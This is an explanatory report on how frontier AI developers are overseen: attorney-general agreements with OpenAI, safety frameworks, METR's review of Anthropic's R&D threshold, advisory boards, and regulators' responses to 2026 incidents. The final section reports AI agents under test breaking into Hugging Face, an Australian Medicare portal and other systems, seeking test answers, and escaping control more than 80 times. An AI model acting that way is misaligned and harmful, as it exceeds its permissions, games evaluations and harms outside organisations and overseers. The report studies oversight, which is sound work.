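Delaware Attorney General Jennings secured similar terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists them as conditions of her decision not to object. Under Delaware law, she represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and OpenAI says its beneficiaries are all of humanity.

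Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed his committee's existing authority. The important change was to that authority's legal basis. OpenAI's board gave the committee its powers in 2024 and could have withdrawn them by itself. Now, unlike an ordinary safety framework, the California memorandum ends only if OpenAI and the attorney general both consent in writing, and the San Francisco Superior Court settles disputes.

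Senior managers must also be available to meet Bonta's office every three months, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change in the corporation's mission. He can then demand relevant information and hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. The corporation must also report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

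Under these agreements, the attorneys general can enforce rules on how OpenAI governs itself, but neither can order a test or stop a release, so their oversight of the models is only indirect. If the committee examined a dangerous model and approved it in good faith, the states would have little to enforce.

The duty to ignore shareholders' interests is potentially the strongest term and the hardest to enforce. A director who wanted to release a model for its revenue could still claim that the release served the mission, for example by helping doctors or cyber defenders. To prove a breach, the state would probably need internal messages or minutes that showed the director's motive.

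The wording also leaves unclear whether OpenAI could remove the committee's power to halt releases. The nonprofit must notify Bonta before it materially changes the committee's authority, but it does not explicitly need his permission. If OpenAI tried to remove the power, Bonta could point to the promise that the committee "will continue to have" it. OpenAI could reply that requiring notice of changes implies that some are allowed, and a court would have to decide.

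The second gap is that the nonprofit can appoint the corporation's directors only while it holds special shares, which its own board may decide to give up. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the corporation's board. Bonta would get 21 days' notice of a change of control, which might be enough time to go to court.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, an early critic of the agreements, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He said there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about two delays weakens that argument, though it does not prove that the committee forced OpenAI to do anything its managers strongly opposed.

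In September 2026 Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's record against twenty commitments in the agreements. It judged that OpenAI had kept five and presumed it had kept another eight. It listed three as potential breaches: the duty to put the mission first, the support the corporation must give the nonprofit, and the independence of the directors. It rated one as only partly met and the other three as uncertain or not yet due.

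Its authors come from campaign groups with a strong view of OpenAI, and they relied on public information. Even so, the number of things they had to presume indicates how much was not public. A year after the agreements, outsiders still could not see the contract that gives the committee its approval right or learn how OpenAI defines a safety and security matter.

That definition matters because models can cause harm before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were undergoing internal tests. The committee's remit covers developing models as well as releasing them, so it could arguably have stopped those tests if it had known about the danger. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, but by September the company had not disclosed whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes.

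Bonta's November lawsuit over the attack does not depend on the restructuring agreement, and the memorandum does not affect either side's rights in other litigation. If the lawsuit forces OpenAI to hand over internal records, those records could still give Bonta the evidence he would need to show that directors had put money before the mission.

### Two versions of a safety framework

State law can also make internal promises enforceable. California can penalise a large developer that breaks its published safety framework, and companies have responded by writing separate frameworks for legal compliance.

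OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain compared it with the company's older Preparedness Framework and found it weaker. In the older framework, OpenAI commits to stop developing a model further once it reaches a critical capability level, and to work with outside evaluators. An internal Safety Advisory Group is responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The newer framework omits the commitment to stop and the group's responsibility, and under it OpenAI only "may" seek outside input. It also largely leaves out models the company uses internally.

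Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who co-wrote that comparison, says Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker framework of this kind. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin complains that Anthropic's version has no binding provisions on internal use.

A company has a sensible reason to separate legal duties from ambitions, because the threat of a fine might otherwise make it drop the ambitions. But the separation also means that a state may be unable to penalise a company for ignoring its own safety advisers. The state might still have a case if the company had misled the public about the advisers' role.

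The Preparedness Framework has influenced at least one decision. When the model later released as GPT-6 Astra approached the critical level for cyberattacks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and testing. The framework did not yet specify any safeguards for that level. OpenAI had planned to write them before a model reached it, and announced in August that it would update the framework. A safety body will find it harder to set strict rules if it must write them while a finished model is awaiting release.

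### Teams that OpenAI dissolved

Committees depend on technical staff to find problems that might justify a delay. OpenAI has repeatedly dissolved teams that did this work or related research.

The best-known was the Superalignment team, which OpenAI created in July 2023. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. This amount was fixed, so its share of the total would have shrunk as OpenAI bought more chips.

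OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised computing power. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its research teams.

In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for highly capable AI, and moved the staff to other parts of the company. In early 2026 it did the same with its Mission Alignment team, which had six or seven people.

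This explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Researchers who work beside the people training a model may notice problems sooner than a separate team would and get them fixed more easily. But a product manager can give them other work, and nobody outside the company can tell how much time they still spend on safety. A separate team at least has a leader who can complain publicly when the company breaks a promise, as Leike did.

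Developers do not regularly publish the number of people who work on safety. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, estimated in August 2024 that the company's staff working on the long-term safety of highly capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. This is one person's estimate, it is more than two years old, and it excludes people who worked on the safety of current products. If each company published a yearly figure using a fixed definition of safety work, outsiders could check whether spreading out the work had reduced it.

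### METR's review of Anthropic's threshold

Outside reviewers can check a company's judgement even without legal power. The most detailed example concerns how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Faster research matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may have less and less time to test each one.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for this, which the company can meet in two ways, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains. It could build a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or its models could start to improve twice as fast as before:

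a = (progress in a year now) ÷ (progress in a year at the earlier pace) ≥ 2.

To meet the threshold, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling in the pace of progress, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. Faster progress that came only from hiring more people or buying more chips would not count. Anthropic can also meet the threshold if it expects such a doubling but has not yet observed one.

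Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered its models up to 15 July. In the public version, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. It also gave METR a fuller private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put the central estimate there just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold of making two years of ordinary progress in one year. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one indicator implied 1.97 years of progress in a year.

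Nobody can measure progress precisely enough to be sure whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In its wider assessment, which used data up to October, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's public statement could therefore have been correct, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not crossed the threshold in July. But readers of the public version had no way to know how close the estimate was to the threshold.

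Anthropic then changed its public position within about two weeks:

- On 26 October, in the prospectus for its share sale, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. It also said it might meet the threshold "imminently", as Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported.
- On 5 November, METR published its review and its wider assessment.
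- On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said that this model did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.
- On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

It is unclear whether METR forced the admission, because Anthropic had warned investors three days before METR published. METR's researchers had been discussing the data with Anthropic's staff since August, so they may have influenced that warning, but the company may also have reached the same view on its own.

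The prospectus probably mattered too, because US securities law lets investors sue a company over materially misleading statements in one. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic therefore used a document in which an omission could have been expensive to disclose that it had crossed a safety threshold. METR could not impose a comparable cost.

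An earlier review is better evidence that METR can influence what Anthropic publishes. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR updated its review to account for them.

### What crossing the threshold changed

Meeting the threshold did not stop a release or pause Anthropic's research. The policy calls for more security research, closer testing of models for hidden goals, and records of all critical AI development work. AI systems would search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Calvin criticises the current version of the policy for dropping earlier commitments to slow down or stop if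 the company could not show that the risks were acceptable.

Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead. Amodei called in September for the whole industry to slow down. The argument against pausing alone has some merit, but it means that Anthropic's safety body can find that the company has crossed a serious threshold and still have no rule requiring it to stop anything.

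Anthropic has told investors that it does not expect Claude to be able to build successive models safely without meaningful human supervision. It is considering a policy change to keep people in charge of that work, but has not yet adopted one.

### Who controls the reviewer's evidence

METR had unusually good access. Between 12 August and 29 October it saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, and internal staff surveys. It also held about 15 interviews. It did not ask to use the unreleased models, and Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

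The public saw much less of the evidence than METR did. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. These terms were better than those for a separate METR review of the same risk report, published on 20 October. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could have vetoed that review entirely, though it made no redactions.

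McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up their research, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

That is a good reason not to publish the details, but not to withhold them from a public authority that can protect secrets. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the information. A second group of experts could then check METR's conclusion without revealing the details to competitors. METR's own staff interpreted the evidence differently. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, thought after reading her colleagues' report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

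Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the right to request an outside review of the August risk report but had not done so, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed the report at the invitation of Anthropic's management, and managers who dislike a reviewer's findings can decline to invite it again. Dropping a critical reviewer would be harder for them if the trust commissioned its own reviews and chose the reviewers.

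### Employees' doubts and outside ratings

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, grades AI developers in six areas, including governance and accountability. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. The grades rely heavily on what companies publish, so they are a better guide to which developers have written rules than to which ones follow them.

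On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

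OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Employees were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. If that happened, the power to block releases would have little effect, and a safety body would need authority over training and internal use. OpenAI's committee may already have some of that authority, depending on how the company defines a safety matter. Anthropic's trust would have to persuade the directors it elects.

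## Do advisory boards change decisions?

Advisory boards sometimes change a company's plans, mostly when their members object in public and the company cares about its reputation. The change may not last. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, followed its ethics board's advice against facial recognition in 2019 but was testing the technology on officers' cameras six years later. None of the boards below can stop the release of an AI model. The EU's Scientific Panel comes closest, because it can make a regulator decide within two weeks whether to act.

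| Board | Who must respond to its advice | Can outsiders read the advice? | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council (2019) | Nobody | Google planned a summary | The council never met |
| Axon's AI Ethics Board (2018–2022) | Axon had to consult it on some plans | Yes, until Axon removed the reports | Nine of 12 members resigned |
| OpenAI's well-being council (since 2025) | Nobody | Not routinely | No formal consequence |
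| US Homeland Security AI board (2024–2025) | Nobody | Its main framework only | No formal consequence |
| US National AI Advisory Committee | Nobody | Yes | No formal consequence |
| UN scientific panel on AI (since 2025) | Nobody | Yes, in a yearly report | No formal consequence |
| EU Scientific Panel (since 2026) | The EU AI Office | Opinions, unless confidential; alerts unclear | The Office closes the alert |
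| Meta's Oversight Board (since 2020) | Meta | Yes | Meta must answer publicly |

### Boards that advise companies

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members, who would meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition. Time reported that within a week one of them had declined the invitation and Google employees had petitioned against another. Under pressure from its employees, Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had a chance to change any company decisions.

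Axon's board had more influence. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and persuading the company to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. Axon rejected some of the board's other advice.

The board then spent more than a year studying a proposal to put Tasers on police drones and voted 8–4 against even a small pilot in spring 2022. On 2 June, shortly after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, chief executive Rick Smith announced a much larger plan to station the drones in schools. Barry Friedman, a former chair of the board, said its operating principles required Axon to consult it first. Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June, and Axon paused the project the same day, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*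 (2022).

The resignations achieved what the vote had not, but board members can resign only once, and afterwards they can no longer see what the company is planning. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) found that Axon had removed the old board's reports from its website and set up a new council, led by an Axon executive, whose reports were not on the site. In 2023 Axon was still exploring the idea of Taser-armed drones, although it had not shipped any.

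In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that can recognise about 7,000 people on a watch list, Sentinel Colorado reported. Smith says the technology has become much more accurate since 2019. Friedman wants Axon to publish its evaluations so that others can check this claim. The old board could have asked for the evaluations before the trial began.

OpenAI set up its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025 with eight members, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. They work in fields such as psychology and psychiatry. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) said the company remained responsible for its decisions and had already consulted individual members about which parental controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents. Advice like this is easy for a company to accept because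 it improves a product the company already wants to release.

The council's first known conflict with OpenAI was over a plan to let adults have erotic chats with ChatGPT. Chief executive Sam Altman announced the plan hours after OpenAI introduced the council. OpenAI later told the members it would go ahead, and in January 2026 they objected unanimously. *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says they feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would get past the age checks. OpenAI's age-detection system had at times mistaken about 12 per cent of minors for adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week, so that error rate could have given around 12 million of them access.

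OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely in March. The council may have influenced the decision, but employees and investors had also objected, and the age checks did not work well enough, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The public learned of the council's vote through the press, not from OpenAI.

### Boards that advise governments

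The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) created an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board in April 2024 to advise it on AI in critical infrastructure, such as energy and transport. Its 22 members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, according to Lincoln Daily News' *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board*. The homeland security secretary chaired the board and could dismiss any member. DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) also exempted the board from the federal law on advisory committees, which normally requires public meetings, according to The Fulcrum.

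The board helped DHS write a framework that November. The framework proposed voluntary responsibilities for AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and others, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. Company heads were useful board members because they could put its advice into practice. But they had a commercial interest in keeping the responsibilities voluntary, and closed meetings would have hidden any proposals they opposed.

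On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, the acting secretary of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ended all memberships of its advisory committees. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) published a letter to the acting secretary's successor that called the decision "brash and shortsighted". DHS formally ended the AI board on 7 March, less than eleven months after its creation (*Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees*, 2025).

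The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) has a firmer legal basis, because a 2020 statute calls for it. It advises the president, and NIST's *NAIAC* (2025) lists its published recommendations on subjects that include AI safety and the testing of police AI tools. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) names a Google senior vice-president as vice-chair and lists an Anthropic co-founder, academics and a trade-union official among the members.

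A president who doesn't want an advisory committee's advice can ignore it, even if a statute keeps the committee in existence. In January 2025 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee approved ten priorities for the new administration, according to FedScoop. In July 2026 it had no meetings scheduled, and people had to email to request a list of its members, according to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*.

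The planned members of Trump's science council include the heads of Nvidia and Meta, according to Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*. So when the White House asked its science advisers for a report on AI risks in autumn 2026, some of those advisers ran companies that sell AI chips and models. They know the technology well, but any strict rules they recommended would cost their companies money.

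The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members the following February by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. The panel reviews existing research and must write a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not tell governments what to do. The UN's climate science panel works in a similar way, and its reports have given negotiators a shared set of facts. The AI panel could do the same, but it has no power to obtain unpublished evidence from developers.

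### How the EU panel's alerts work

The EU's Scientific Panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a general-purpose AI model. European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) set out the procedure:

1. Members prepare an alert if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. They can also do so if they suspect that it meets the legal test for a model with systemic risk, which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.
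2. More than half of the panel's members must approve the alert, which means at least 31 of the current 60.
3. The panel sends it through a secure channel with the relevant facts, its reasons and a contact at the company.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or order measures. If it asks the panel for more details, the two weeks start only once it has them.
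5. If the Office decides to act, it first informs the AI Board of member states, and three experts advise the Commission on the measures. Otherwise it closes the alert.

The Commission can use its powers without an alert, so an alert mainly adds a deadline and the judgement of at least 31 experts. An alert could still help if officials were reluctant to confront a large developer, because they would have to make a decision instead of putting it off.

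The procedure is weaker when the Office decides not to act. The Office must give reasons if it refuses the panel's request to obtain information from a developer, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert. The panel's secretariat must publish opinions and recommendations, except where they contain trade secrets or other protected information. The regulation does not specify whether an alert counts as an opinion or recommendation. Panel members must also keep what they learn confidential, so an expert who resigned over a closed alert might be unable to explain why.

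No public report of an alert had appeared by late November 2026. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and its vice-chair met the AI Board and the Advisory Forum that month, and Uuk mentions no alert in his summary of the meetings. The panel may still have sent one, since an alert might never become public. In August, the Commission also began questioning developers about security on its own initiative, which gave the panel less reason to prompt it.

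In July 2025, MLex reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts to monitor models during the year before its full powers began. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so nobody could send an alert for the first ten months.

The rules protect the panel's independence from developers reasonably well. Members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish their interests. They are less independent of the Commission, which appoints them and pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested. Experts who prepare an alert on their own initiative therefore do it unpaid.

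The panel may also lack expertise. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, criticised the rule that each member state should normally have at least one expert on the panel, and wanted more people with direct experience of testing frontier models. The rule allows exceptions where a country has no suitable applicant. A lack of specialists could still make alerts harder to pass, because a majority of the whole panel must accept what may be a very technical case.

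The EU's Advisory Forum has a broader membership and less power, as it cannot send alerts. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reports that it brings together companies, academics, civil society groups and EU agencies to advise on matters such as technical standards. At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, it elected two co-chairs, adopted its rules of procedure and discussed whether to work on AI companions or AI agents. This shows that the forum is active but not yet that it changes decisions, as one would expect from a body less than six months old.

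### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people can post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta has agreed to carry out the board's ruling on an individual post unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes. Meta may reject these, but it must respond publicly within 60 days.

By late 2025 the board had made more than 300 recommendations. By its own count, Meta had carried out about three-quarters of them at least partly, or had reported progress. As with the US transport investigators' 80 per cent, a high adoption rate can include many minor changes, because a clearer notice to users counts as much as a new rule on hate speech. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its hate-speech rules. In April the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily.

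The binding power of Meta's Oversight Board would be hard to transfer to AI model releases. A ruling on a post affects one piece of content, which the board can see and compare with published rules. To judge a new model, a board would need specialist staff and access to the model and its test results before the launch. Blocking the release could cost the developer far more than restoring a post costs Meta. A release is also more like a change of policy, and Meta's board can only give advice on policy.

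The duty to reply would be much easier to copy. An AI developer could publish its board's advice on each major release, leaving out sensitive details, and explain any decision not to follow it. Customers and regulators would then at least know when the developer's own advisers had objected.

### Credibility and its price

Critics argue that advisory boards mainly make a company or government look responsible. A company benefits from its advisers' reputations as soon as it names them, whether or not it later listens to them. OpenAI's council partly fits this criticism. The company announced a major product change within hours of introducing the council and later told members that their objections would not stop the change. Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, told The Markup that ethics needs law as a "backstop".

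A company that benefits from respected advisers can also be hurt when they leave. Axon's pause is good evidence of this. Besides the bad publicity, a foundation that owned Axon shares asked other shareholders to vote to end the drone project, partly because Smith had not properly consulted the board. If Axon had not had a board, shareholders could not have accused it of breaking a promise to consult one.

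But resignations would probably achieve less at a frontier developer than they did at Axon. Friedman thought the drone was at least a couple of years away, so Axon lost little by pausing it. A developer that held back a finished model would lose revenue and perhaps its lead over rivals. Resignations after a launch might also come too late, especially if people had already downloaded the model.

Advisers are therefore most likely to change a decision when the company has not yet spent heavily on the product and they are free to publish their objections. A large developer could strengthen their position by committing in its safety framework to consult them and respond publicly. California could then penalise the company for breaking that commitment, though the advice itself would not be binding.

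## What did oversight bodies do after AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, oversight bodies mostly asked the companies for information. The European Commission, California, other US states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, sent questions to OpenAI. California also sued OpenAI. By early December no government had publicly ordered either company to change or stop its tests. Both companies had tightened their testing before they received the first formal demand.

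### The incidents

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company had stopped the intrusion and told law enforcement, but did not yet know whose agent was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the attackers. It had been testing how well they could hack, with some safeguards switched off, and the models had gone looking for the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part.

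Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test logs. On 30 July it disclosed that its Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests run by an outside contractor. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told California legislators that the company searched the logs because of the Hugging Face attack (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). OpenAI's disclosure therefore led Anthropic to find and report three more cases before any regulator had formally asked about them.

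The Australian break-in happened earlier, on 19 June Australian time, but became public later. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

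### Who learned what, and when

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI notices irregular activity by its agents |
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal, and nobody in Australia notices |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an unknown AI agent has attacked it |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that the agents were its own |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three break-ins |
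| 31 July | The Commission says both companies briefed it before going public; Democrats on a House committee ask OpenAI for a briefing |
| 10 August | California legislators question both companies |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the Medicare breach internally |
| 24 August | The Commission sends its first requests for information (probable date) |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its main account of the Hugging Face attack |
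| Early September | California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announces an investigation |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the Medicare portal |
| 19 September | The Australian prime minister's office and AI Safety Institute have learned of the breach |
| 24 September | Australia tells the public |
| 30 September | Bonta serves a subpoena on OpenAI; an FTC official confirms an industry-wide inquiry |
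| 14 October | The FTC sends formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios |
| 6 November | The Commission asks both companies specific questions about the incidents |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans formal investigations |

Australia waited longest to be notified. OpenAI emailed the agency, Services Australia, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI's own security team recorded it. A 15-day deadline like California's would have required OpenAI to report by 27 August.

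Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened after the breach from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. OpenAI emailed an address for public tip-offs and described the problem as a "security vulnerability". Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily inbox check, and did not confirm the weakness until 15 September. News of the breach took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute.

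Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and criticised the company's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI was reviewing billions of test and training runs, which partly explains why it took until August to find the breach, but not the delay over the following month. Australia also contributed to the delay, since its systems did not detect the break-in and its staff missed the email. Albanese said the investigation would look at why the government had not detected the breach itself.

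European Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission privately about the first incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had to learn of the Hugging Face attack from a blog post. His complaint could still be accurate, because the officials spoke for the Commission and not for Parliament.

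By November the Commission had found that private briefings were not enough. Commissioner Virkkunen said OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She explained that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. In one case that reporters uncovered, OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May, Mission Local notes, citing Reuters. It is unclear whether Virkkunen had that case in mind.

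### What each body could do

| Body | Powers it could use | What it did | Known effect on the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Set conditions, stop a release | Oversaw OpenAI's review | OpenAI briefed it on new controls, but it is unclear whether it ordered any |
| AISI | None | Received lessons from OpenAI | None |
| CAISSI | None | Received lessons from OpenAI | None |
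| EU AI Office | All five for models on the EU market; disputed for internal tests | Demanded information | Both companies answered the first requests |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Obtain information about incidents above a threshold | Decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below it | None |
| California's attorney general | Obtain information; ask a court for conditions and penalties | Issued a subpoena and sued | OpenAI revealed more than 80 losses of control |
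| Fifteen other states, led by Iowa | Obtain information; ask a court for conditions and penalties | Asked OpenAI for information | None |
| FTC | Obtain information; ask a court for conditions and penalties | Sent formal demands | None |
| Australian government | None specific to AI | Set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation | None |
| House Democrats | None while in the minority | Asked for a briefing | None |
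| California courts | Set conditions and penalties, if the claimants win | Had not ruled | None |

AISI and CAISSI, the two institutes with the most relevant expertise, could get only the information that OpenAI volunteered. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the California hearing that the company had begun sharing with both institutes what it had learned about testing models safely. CAISSI could not include these lessons in public reports because of the June ban on publishing its assessments.

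According to Schwab and colleagues, AISI reported in July that agents in its own tests had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people nineteen times across ten test runs. Virkkunen has also named independent evaluators among the organisations that lost control of agents. Evaluators therefore need the same controls as developers. A regulator that gained the right to test a model's hacking skills would also have to show that it could contain the model.

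California's Office of Emergency Services says the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The law also leaves a gap for smaller models, because the reporting duty covers only incidents involving a developer's "frontier models", according to the statute's text on CounselStack. Guru told legislators that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model.

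At the same hearing, Bauer-Kahan, the privacy committee's chair, asked who should be liable when an AI agent breaks into a computer system without a human attacker. She noted that a person who does this commits a crime and must pay for the damage. Guru deferred the policy question to a colleague but suggested that the law's threshold might need to be lower.

Attorney General Bonta obtained more information than any other official. OpenAI admitted 80 or more losses of control to his office, which was more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). This suggests that an official with legal powers can learn things that companies don't disclose voluntarily, though it isn't clear whether the subpoena produced the figure.

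In his lawsuit, Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the court granted the injunction Bonta wants, it would be the first binding condition to result from these incidents.

Bonta can also investigate what OpenAI's managers knew after the first signs of trouble in May, which the best independent study of the attack did not cover. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined what OpenAI's agents did, with the company's permission, but their review covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to assess its safeguards, the extent of its security failures, or how well it had investigated and fixed them.

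The other states have published less. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the model behind the attack without adequate safeguards. OpenAI says the model was an internal prototype it never meant to release. The difference matters because a consumer-protection case about a product that customers bought would be much simpler than one about an experiment.

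At the federal level, the FTC's inquiry was the first official US enforcement action concerning rogue agents, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. It concerns the dangers that technology from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers may pose to consumers. A day before an FTC official spoke about the inquiry, the heads of several AI companies signed Trump's voluntary safety pact, which commits them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Some of those companies were also under investigation by the FTC.

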